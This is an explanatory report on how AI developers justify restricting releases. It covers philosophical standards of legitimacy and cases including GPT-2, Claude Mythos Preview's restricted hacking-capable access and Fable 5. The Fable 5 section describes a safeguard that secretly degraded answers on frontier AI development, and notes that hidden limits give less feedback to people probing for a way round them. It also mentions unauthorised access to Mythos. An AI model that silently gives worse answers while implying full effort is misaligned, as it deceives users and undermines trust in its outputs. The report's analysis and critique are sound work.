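The rural patient can't reasonably reject restricted access, since wide release would put other patients, and probably her, in more danger. But she can reasonably reject letting the developer choose the firms freely, because the published measure would address her complaint without burdening anyone much. A security company outside the 40 might lose contracts. That complaint is real but weaker than hers, and it would still be weaker if fifty companies made it.

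People can also object to how a principle treats them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it. A rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk there would preserve the lawn but still be objectionable. Leaving out a security firm because it buys from a rival is a much milder wrong, but the firm could fairly complain that the reason had nothing to do with hospitals.

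*What we owe to each other by T. M. Scanlon* notes that Scanlon recognised his formula might seem empty, because supporters of other moral theories also think that nobody could reasonably reject their principles. Utilitarians, for example, would say this of their principle that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. The ban on adding up complaints gives Scanlon's formula more content, since utilitarians routinely add up benefits and harms.

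Risk is harder for contractualists to handle. Suppose that a release adds a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of ten million patients, so that about ten of them will probably die. Before the release, each patient has only a tiny complaint, which a modest benefit might outweigh, but afterwards ten people have the gravest possible complaint. Contractualists disagree about which of these points of view to take, and since most release decisions involve small risks to many people, the choice can determine whether a decision is defensible. The standard also has a practical weakness, because a developer who applies it in private decides which objections are reasonable.

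### Public reasons

John Rawls's doctrine of public reason concerns political power in a society whose members will always disagree about religion and the good life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes it, the doctrine holds that people who justify the use of that power should appeal only to reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. A Christian may follow her faith in her own life, but if she wants a law against abortion, she needs reasons that don't depend on her faith. A developer that adopted this standard would have to justify its decisions with reasons of this kind, but it would not need people's actual agreement or have to show that its moral views were correct.

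"Patients should not die because criminals shut down a hospital" is a public reason. "Any delay in AI progress is a loss to the trillions of people who might otherwise live in the far future" is probably not one, because it rests on a view about future people that many reasonable citizens reject. A developer that held this view would have to defend the hospital plan on other grounds.

But people on both sides of a release decision can usually find public reasons. Those who want every hospital to have the model can appeal to patient safety as sincerely as those who want to restrict it. Rawls's standard excludes some bad arguments but still leaves the developer to choose among the good ones. His critics add that people disagree about justice as well as religion, and question why only religious disagreements should disqualify a reason.

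It is also doubtful that the standard applies to companies. Coercion is what usually needs public justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, and Rawls thought political power needed justifying because it is always coercive. A developer that turns down a customer does not coerce anyone. It could still adopt the standard voluntarily, and Lazar argues that some companies now govern people in ways that call for a similar justification.

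Developers can also use public reason insincerely. The hospital developer might have picked the 40 firms to please its customers, then talked about patients because that sounded better. Scanlon partly answers this worry in his later work, arguing that an agent's intention does not directly settle whether an act is permissible. If a dying patient wants a drug that will relieve her pain but also kill her, most people think the doctor may give it to her whatever his private aim. By the same logic, a greedy developer can make a defensible decision. But Scanlon accepts that intentions help to predict what people will do next. If the 40 firms are paying for exclusivity, we should expect the developer to extend the six months to twelve.

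### The publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the policy behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The test is whether the policy could still work if everybody knew about it. Rawls later made a related demand of moral rules. *Publicity in morality* (2010) explains that such rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use to justify themselves to others.

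The test allows details to stay secret as long as the rule behind them can be made public. Police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids. Similarly, the hospital developer can't publish the flaws before anyone has fixed them, but it can publish its rule of first telling only those able to fix a flaw, then telling everyone else after a set period.

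Whether a policy survives being made public depends largely on how generally one states it. "We chose the firms that pay us most" might cause enough outrage to defeat the plan, while "We chose suitable partners" would cause none, because it doesn't reveal how the partners were chosen. Kant gave no rule for picking the right level of detail. The philosopher David Luban addresses the related problem of why a policy's failure in public should count against it at all. He thinks it counts only if the resistance that defeats the policy has at least some moral justification. Anger from excluded hospitals would meet that condition, but criminals rushing to exploit a published flaw would not.

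Passing the test does not prove that a policy is right, and powerful actors pass it too easily. Kant thought that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten to execute rebels, because the announcement would not weaken him. A developer with no serious rival might announce that it sells protection to the highest bidder without losing anything. So the test may be least useful for checking dominant developers, even though they need it more than other companies do.

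Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, rejected the idea that an action must be defensible to the public to be right. He thought it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, for example because others would copy it badly. He added that this doctrine should itself be kept secret. A developer could use the same reasoning to justify misleading the public for the public's own good. Luban replies to this kind of reasoning that leaders may be no wiser than the people they keep secrets from, since they may not have been selected for wisdom.

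Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) turned the test into something closer to a procedure. According to Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, someone tempted to lie should first look for truthful alternatives and weigh the effects, then imagine how reasonable people would respond to her reasons, and finally put those reasons to real people. These should include friends and colleagues but also "persons of all allegiances", who differ from her in outlook and experience. Bok wanted outsiders because liars easily convince themselves that they mean well, while the people they deceive almost never agree.

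Keeping a secret is different from lying, but a developer's staff could fool themselves about either. Before the launch, the hospital developer could have explained its plan in confidence to a rural hospital manager, a nurse, an excluded security firm and a harsh critic of AI companies. This would take little time or money and would not reveal any flaws, but it would still only provide advice from people the developer had picked.

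### A fair procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on a problem much like the developer's. American health insurers had to decide which treatments to pay for, and patients had little reason to accept a private company's word on the matter. Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", first appeared in a 1997 article about what they called the legitimacy problem for insurers, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*. Researchers have since applied it to public health systems as well. It has four conditions:

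| Condition | What it requires | The hospital plan |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Everyone can see the decision and the reasons for it | The developer announced the restriction but not how it chose the firms |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people can agree that the reasons are relevant | Nobody can judge reasons the developer has not given; "already a customer" would probably fail |
| Appeal and revision | People can challenge the decision, and new arguments or evidence can change it | Other firms can't even apply |
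| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the other conditions hold | Nobody does |

According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, Daniels and Sabin started from the premise that people agree more easily on a fair process than on the principles for a fair result. On this view, a decision can be legitimate without being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a "not guilty" verdict, which we can accept after a fair trial even if we think the defendant did it.

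Hutton Ferris and Kniess explain that public participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy under the framework, so neither the 62% nor the 48% matters directly here. Daniels did not think participants could represent the public, because the public doesn't elect them and can't recall them. He valued participation because it can bring out more of the relevant reasons and make the process more transparent.

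This may concede too much to experts. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* evaluated a programme for managing hospital waiting times against the four conditions. It found that the programme only partly met the relevance condition. Many stakeholders had taken part in the programme's decisions, but the public had not, so there was no way to know whether the experts had picked the reasons the public would have picked. An AI developer whose security staff choose all the criteria would have the same weakness.

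Enforcement is another weakness. It can be voluntary, according to *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital. A developer could therefore claim to meet all four conditions while policing itself, and drop the appeals process once it became expensive. An outside enforcer would make the claim much more believable.

Even so, these conditions suit restricted access better than the other readings do. Giving a scarce and dangerous tool to 40 firms is rationing, and the framework was designed for companies that ration. An excluded hospital can appeal and get access a week later. The conditions suit full release less well, because a person whom an attacker later harms doesn't know beforehand that she needs to appeal.

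### It looks right in hindsight

Developers often hope that results will vindicate them. The philosopher Bernard Williams explored a version of this idea in his essay *Moral Luck*. He imagined a painter, based loosely on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art, and argued that only success could justify the choice. The painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed, so he can't know whether he is justified. Williams did not claim that success would remove the family's grounds for complaint.

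The outcome is a poor guide to whether the hospital developer took too big a risk. If the plan had a 10% chance of leaking the model to criminals, there would be no leak nine times out of ten, and the plan would look fine even if a 10% risk was reckless. A successful plan may also leave little evidence that it worked, because the news doesn't report attacks that never happen.

*Trustworthiness, Viability, and the AI Off Switch*, a post about a dispute over whether two Anthropic models should stay online, argues that trust comes from publishing rules in advance, applying them consistently and letting others challenge them, rather than from a single decision turning out well. Saunders makes a similar point about the race to build advanced AI. He recommends principles that limit the damage if the person following them turns out to be wrong. A developer that relies on hindsight to justify its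 decision has not prepared for that possibility.

A better way to look back is to ask whether people acted reasonably on what they knew at the time, as investigators of an air crash can ask about the pilots. Reviewers of the hospital plan could do the same, which would set luck aside and might catch a bad decision that happened to end well. But they would need some standard of reasonableness, so they would be applying one of the other readings after the fact. Fullinwider allows for this when he says that someone who could not test a lie beforehand can sometimes justify it to others afterwards.

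### Reasons without authorization

A developer could publish excellent reasons for its decisions and hear appeals even if no one outside the company had agreed that it should decide. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that this would not be enough. He discusses the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to shape how Claude behaves. He calls it admirably transparent and thinks its writers are serious, but he argues that "Publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to those it governs." Transparency lets people see how a company uses its power, but in his view only democratic authorization can give the company the right to that power.

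Abiri thinks that even if Anthropic decides thoughtfully, it may not be the right body to decide. His example is a dispute in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company for resisting, but he does not think the limits on military AI should depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive. He wants public institutions to set them, and has proposed that the public help write the constitutions that govern AI models.

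His argument also applies to Daniels and Sabin's conditions. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri grants that written rules, reasoned rulings and appeals can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but they don't justify letting the company make those decisions. The hospital developer can't even point to a contract with the rural patient, as an insurer can with its members.

I would separate two claims here.

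Abiri is right that good reasons do not amount to permission, but a decision made without permission can still be defensible. The man in the reflective vest has a good defence for closing a street under a falling tree, though he has no right to direct traffic the next day. Permission does not guarantee good reasons either, as Oregon's ranking of vasectomies above hip replacements suggests.

Public acceptance of a company's decision doesn't show that the company had a right to make it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the descriptive sense and cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang. They found that the bare forms of law, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see policies, including censorship of online speech, as more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. If people can come to accept power that no public authorized,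 the case for authorization has to rest on moral arguments such as Lazar's.

### What the developer would have to answer

- **Majority approval:** Do most people support the plan now, and does it leave a minority badly exposed?
- **Approval after discussion:** Would a representative sample still support it after hearing the best case against it, and who wrote the briefings?
- **Reasonable rejection and public reasons:** Who has the weightiest objection, and would another plan meet it without burdening someone else more? Do the reasons depend on a philosophy or religion that many people reject?
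- **Publicity:** Could the company announce its real rule for choosing the 40 firms, in enough detail to be informative, and carry on?
- **Fair procedure:** Where can an excluded hospital read the reasons, how does it appeal, and who can force the company to listen?
- **Hindsight:** What result would count as failure, and did the company write that down before the launch?

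## How were the decisions to hold back GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview judged?

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit security flaws in software, to about 50 organisations instead of putting it on general sale. Commentators often compare the two decisions, some as examples of prudence and others as examples of hype. Each case needs separate verdicts on whether the danger was real, whether the company handled it well, and whether the company should have decided alone.

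| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Was the risk real?** | Yes in principle, but probably small for this model | Yes for exploiting flaws; less clear for finding them |
| **Was the choice sound?** | A cheap precaution that probably prevented little | Sound to hold the model back; the first choice of partners left gaps |
| **Was the process legitimate?** | Thin, but delaying one's own text generator needs little authority | Acceptable for declining to sell; inadequate for choosing who could defend themselves first |

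Neither company held a public consultation before it decided.

### GPT-2's nine months

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages, and its fluency surprised even people who knew the field. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue system's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

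OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", though the press summed it up as "too dangerous to release". OpenAI knew that other groups could build a similar model, and it hoped to give researchers time to discuss the consequences first.

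In February, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It followed with versions of 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe all of this as one staged release. But in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it switched to a staged release, according to MIT Technology Review.

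Between the steps, OpenAI let four research groups study the larger models. Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its output. The groups were not fully independent of OpenAI. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the sharing agreement, partners had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

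OpenAI also took advice. It thanked eleven people, some of them its own staff, for comments on drafts of the February announcement. Over the following months it talked to AI researchers, companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and activists working on online abuse, and it testified in Congress. It also published an email address, and later a form, for anyone who wanted to discuss the subject. OpenAI therefore consulted a fairly wide range of specialists, mostly after the first decision, but it never organised a way to ask ordinary readers, who would have to live with more fake text, what they thought.

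### What the delay turned up

The research gave OpenAI some reasons for caution. OpenAI's August update reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury researchers showed that further training on extremist material could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on.

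Other results favoured release. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI cited this small difference when it released the full model in November, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI's staff had watched websites and forums where people spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They found some people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but these people seemed to lack the skill and resources to do much. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the interest the company was worried about. They also admitted they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, though they knew several governments had experimented with the model.

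Meanwhile, other people were building copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. This is a small-scale example of the unilateralist's curse, since Leahy's restraint made no difference once Gokaslan and Cohen had decided to publish. Because a similar model was public, OpenAI can also take less credit for the lack of visible misuse.

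The evidence suggests that the risk from GPT-2 itself was small, although nobody can know what an immediate release would have led to. Waiting was still reasonable, because OpenAI could reverse the decision at any time and the delay produced useful research. But the delay also left most academics without the full model for nine months.

### The complaint about how OpenAI decided

In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published one of the most useful criticisms, because it set aside whether withholding GPT-2 was correct. The EFF objected that OpenAI had decided alone to break with the field's habit of open publication, and had offered a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. OpenAI had also let a few journalists, but no outside researchers, try the full model before the announcement. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot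 apocalypse" followed, and nobody outside OpenAI could easily check them.

EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means telling a software maker about a flaw and keeping the flaw secret until it is fixed. Nobody could issue a fix for fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. The staged release that OpenAI announced in May partly answered this objection, although it still didn't include a date for the full model.

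EFF wanted OpenAI to consult "a broader quorum of policy experts and researchers" before such decisions. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which argued for release, similarly asked for a team from several fields who knew the history of those fields well. Neither proposal would have given the general public a say. Opinion within the field was split, and the online magazine The Gradient published both *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and a defence of the company, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. The defence argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable way for AI research to progress.

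*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a more specific remedy, in which a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board", would choose who got early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering. Losing access was a minor worry with GPT-2, because everyone could download the model by November 2019. It matters much more when a developer doesn't plan to release a model to everyone.

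### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. They were worried enough about its general abilities that, for the first time, they spent 24 hours checking its behaviour before allowing wide use inside the company. They then found that it could discover "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't know about, and write working attacks, called exploits, that use them.

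*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical account, reports thousands of serious flaws that the model found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, although automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left the model to look overnight for a way to take over a machine, and had a working exploit in the morning.

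The comparison with Anthropic's previous best model is probably more informative than these examples. Anthropic gave both models flaws in the Firefox browser and had them try several hundred times to turn the flaws into attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers who make the same improvements will probably produce models that have it too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) names this jump as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

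Outsiders could not check most of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this and published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the hidden reports. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the report existed in April and has not been changed since. The hashes don't show how many false alarms the model raised.

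### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead offered access to organisations that would use the model to find and fix software flaws. The eleven named partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

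Anthropic had good reasons for this plan. A model that can find flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and defenders need time to write, test and install fixes. Anthropic expects defenders to gain more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but it thought attackers might benefit first if developers released such models carelessly. It also didn't yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model. In June it estimated that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

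Giving large software makers access first also helps people who never get it. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including a company's competitors and hospitals in other countries. Glasswing therefore differs from ordinary rationing, in which a scarce good helps only the person who receives it.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said the first group had not represented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware well. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said a successful attack on the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

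In April Anthropic described the partners it wanted only in general terms, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. In October it opened a larger scheme with three levels of access, to which security teams could apply. The selection had become more open, but the organisations with the longest head start were those Anthropic had picked under the least explicit criteria.

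### A decision outside the published rules

Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back, and the rest of the card supports this. The card applies the policy to four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It kept Mythos Preview off the market because of hacking, which is not one of the four risks and is discussed in a separate chapter.

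Criticizing a company for being more careful than its rules required may seem ungenerous. No policy can anticipate every danger, and a developer that could hold back a model only when it crossed a written threshold would have to ignore any danger the policy had missed. Anthropic also deserves credit for the footnote, since it could have let readers assume that its safety policy had worked as designed.

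But without a rule, nobody has a standard for checking the company's decisions. A rule might have specified how much hacking ability is too much for general release, and which safeguards would make release acceptable. When Anthropic later sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, critics could call it a retreat and Anthropic could call it the plan it had announced in April, and there was no published threshold to settle the argument. Anthropic's executives could also sell the next model with the same abilities without breaking any promise. The restraint depended on their judgement at the time, and other executives, or the same ones with a rival close behind, might judge differently.

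Even the parts of the policy that did apply were open to interpretation. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, but it didn't define the term, so the company was left to interpret its own obligation. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, after many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this probably broke the rule, because no principled definition of public deployment would cover the 40 additional organisations but not the launch partners, whose software reaches most of the internet. Anthropic could reply that a confidential trial isn't public. The same post accepts that the lapse matters little for the danger from the model itself, but takes it as a worrying sign about whether Anthropic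 can follow its own checklists.

### Restraint or marketing?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, thinks the public was misled by a sales pitch. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he writes that Anthropic "played the media like a fiddle" and then began selling the technology with some guardrails, and he compares this with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. The suspicion is reasonable, since warnings about a model's dangers also advertise it, and Anthropic had set a price for its partners to use Mythos Preview from the beginning.

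However, the later sale is weak evidence of bad faith, because Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had suitable safeguards. A better test is whether the claims about the model were true, and there is much more evidence for them than there was for the claims about GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says the industry "rolled its eyes" in 2019, but that the thousands of vulnerabilities make this case different.

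The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

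In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to write exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traced part of this disagreement to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

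The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had paid for a huge amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security start-up AISLE reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the bugs Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a bug may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools.

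So Anthropic's central claim holds up against the strongest version of the marketing charge, though the company may still have benefited from the publicity. The decision was sound if a sudden general release would have given attackers an advantage before defenders could use the same tool, and the exploit-writing results make that likely. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

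Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* cites reports from April that unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview despite the decision to hold it back.

### Who gets to defend themselves first?

Some people who approved of the restriction still disliked how Anthropic chose the partners. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, calls the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness" and considers it sensible to start with the largest software makers. But it says Mythos Preview probably works best on widely used software, which resembles its training data, and least well on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows such a system well could make up for the model's weakness, while Anthropic's engineers lack the specialised knowledge to check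 the system. The essay therefore recommends giving academics and specialists access, and giving everyone else more data, including the rate of false alarms.

The partners also had commercial interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that were not launch partners. Excluded competitors therefore had a fair reason to ask how Anthropic had chosen its partners. These commercial interests don't show that Anthropic chose badly, as it would be hard to protect the world's software without Microsoft.

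A more fundamental objection is that no selection rule could have solved the problem, because choosing any rule means settling political questions that a company has no standing to settle. Even a rule to "protect critical infrastructure first" requires deciding whose infrastructure comes first. A rule based on how many people an attack could harm, like Anthropic's figure of 100 million, would put a popular American software library ahead of New Zealand's entire electricity grid, which serves about five million people. New Zealanders might reasonably prefer that their own government's security agency get the model first.

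Other rules have similar problems. If Anthropic favoured "credible defenders of the common good", its staff would have to decide who is credible and what the common good is. If it favoured democracies, it would have to decide how to treat disputed elections and allies whose democracy was in decline, and then deal with powerful governments it had turned away. Its staff would probably bring some national bias to these questions, even if they meant well.

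The objection is convincing about the hard cases, but it proves less than it seems to. A public body would face the same disagreements and could also choose badly. Its advantage would be that people could challenge its choices through courts, elections or treaties. Anthropic also couldn't have avoided the political question by refusing to choose, since giving the model to everyone would have favoured attackers, and giving it to nobody would have left the flaws in place. Some choices were easy to defend to almost anyone, such as letting the maintainers of the Linux kernel go first. The company's claim to decide weakens as its choices become less like that one and more like ranking one country's hospitals against another's banks.

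The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises a different concern, warning against responding to Mythos with ever-tighter restrictions on access because they would concentrate AI power. A fairer selection committee would not remove this concern, because the group it selected would still have access that everyone else lacked.

### Whose decision was it?

Just Security calls Anthropic's choice apparently reasonable, but stresses that no regulator could have required it and no government could have stopped the company from doing the opposite. It complains that people were "relieved—rather than protected". *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), likewise calls the restraint commendable but voluntary, and both pieces propose binding oversight. They object more to the next company's freedom to release such a model than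 to Anthropic's decision.

Before it decided, Anthropic had what it called ongoing discussions with US officials and let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model. The views of partners, security firms, open-source maintainers and the US government then informed the June expansion. But none of the company's announcements describes a poll, a citizens' panel or an open call for comments on whether to restrict the model or whom to admit. Anthropic could have asked for views on the selection criteria without publishing the flaws, which would have been reckless.

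The lack of consultation matters more for Anthropic's choice of who got access than for its refusal to sell the model, which imposes little on anyone. When a company gives a dangerous product to some defenders before others, it affects how exposed everyone else is, and people who rely on an unprotected water system or hospital can't easily switch to another. Anthropic came closer to meeting Daniels and Sabin's conditions for fair rationing when it explained its criteria in June and widened applications in October. Neither announcement mentions an appeals process for rejected applicants or anyone outside the company who could enforce the criteria.

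Anthropic seems to have recognized part of the problem. In April it suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and public institutions, might be best placed to do this work "in the medium term". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed a similar neutral board five years earlier. But the wider access scheme that opened in October was still Anthropic's own.

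## How were Fable 5's hidden safeguard and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra received?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that secretly made some of its answers worse, then gave up the secrecy the next day after an outcry from researchers. In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in safety tests, and experts largely approved. Both companies acted on their own and cited safety. The reactions differed mainly because Anthropic sold a model without telling customers when they were getting a weaker version, whereas OpenAI openly decided not to sell its model.

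### What the hidden safeguard did

Fable 5 launched with both visible and hidden limits. If a user asked about hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Axios' launch-day report, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, covered only these visible limits.

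The other limit applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples included AI chip design and the pipelines for a model's first and largest round of training. The company disclosed this limit on page 13 of a 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

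Fable 5 answered these requests itself, but Anthropic had deliberately made it less capable at the task. In the original system card, which Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes at length, Anthropic wrote that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". It listed three methods it might use instead: altering the user's request, steering the model's internal activity while it worked, and adjusting a small part of the model through extra training. Two news reports contradict this. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, both wrongly say that Fable 5 passed the requests to a weaker model. Engadget also wrongly says that Anthropic's documentation did not disclose the limit. The confusion may have arisen because Anthropic rewrote the passage on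 11 June, and the card now describes a fallback to Opus. In a later chapter of the revised card, Anthropic still describes the first version as a "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a few customers would bear nearly all of the effect. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would weaken the answers to about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI companies probably send far more traffic than average, which would lower that share, but they would still encounter the limit often.

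### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic's safety argument was that Fable 5 could speed up AI development in general and, in particular, help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's without similar safeguards. The company admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. It had raised the same concern before the launch, in its February Risk Report.

The limit also served Anthropic's business interests by enforcing its terms of service, which already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. The company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). After the outcry, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic had not mentioned national security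 in the original passage. It may have had several good reasons for the limit, but outsiders have less cause to trust one that it gave only after people complained.

None of these reasons explains why Anthropic hid the limit. Its explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, was that hiding the limit let it launch sooner. When a model visibly refuses, someone trying to get round the limit learns which wordings trigger it and can reword the request until it gets through. Making a visible limit robust against such probing takes time. A hidden limit gives an attacker much less feedback, so the developer can aim it more narrowly and catch fewer honest users by mistake.

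This trade-off is real, but counting mistakes is a poor way to judge it. Suppose a hidden limit weakens the answers to 30 requests in every 100,000, while a visible one redirects 60. The visible limit affects twice as many requests, but those users know what happened and can complain or try another company's model. A student who gets a subtly bad training script because of the hidden limit may spend weeks looking for the error in her own work.

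### The backlash

Criticism began within hours of the release. On 10 June Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage and objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Goldman found that the critics included both safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and open-source researchers who usually don't.

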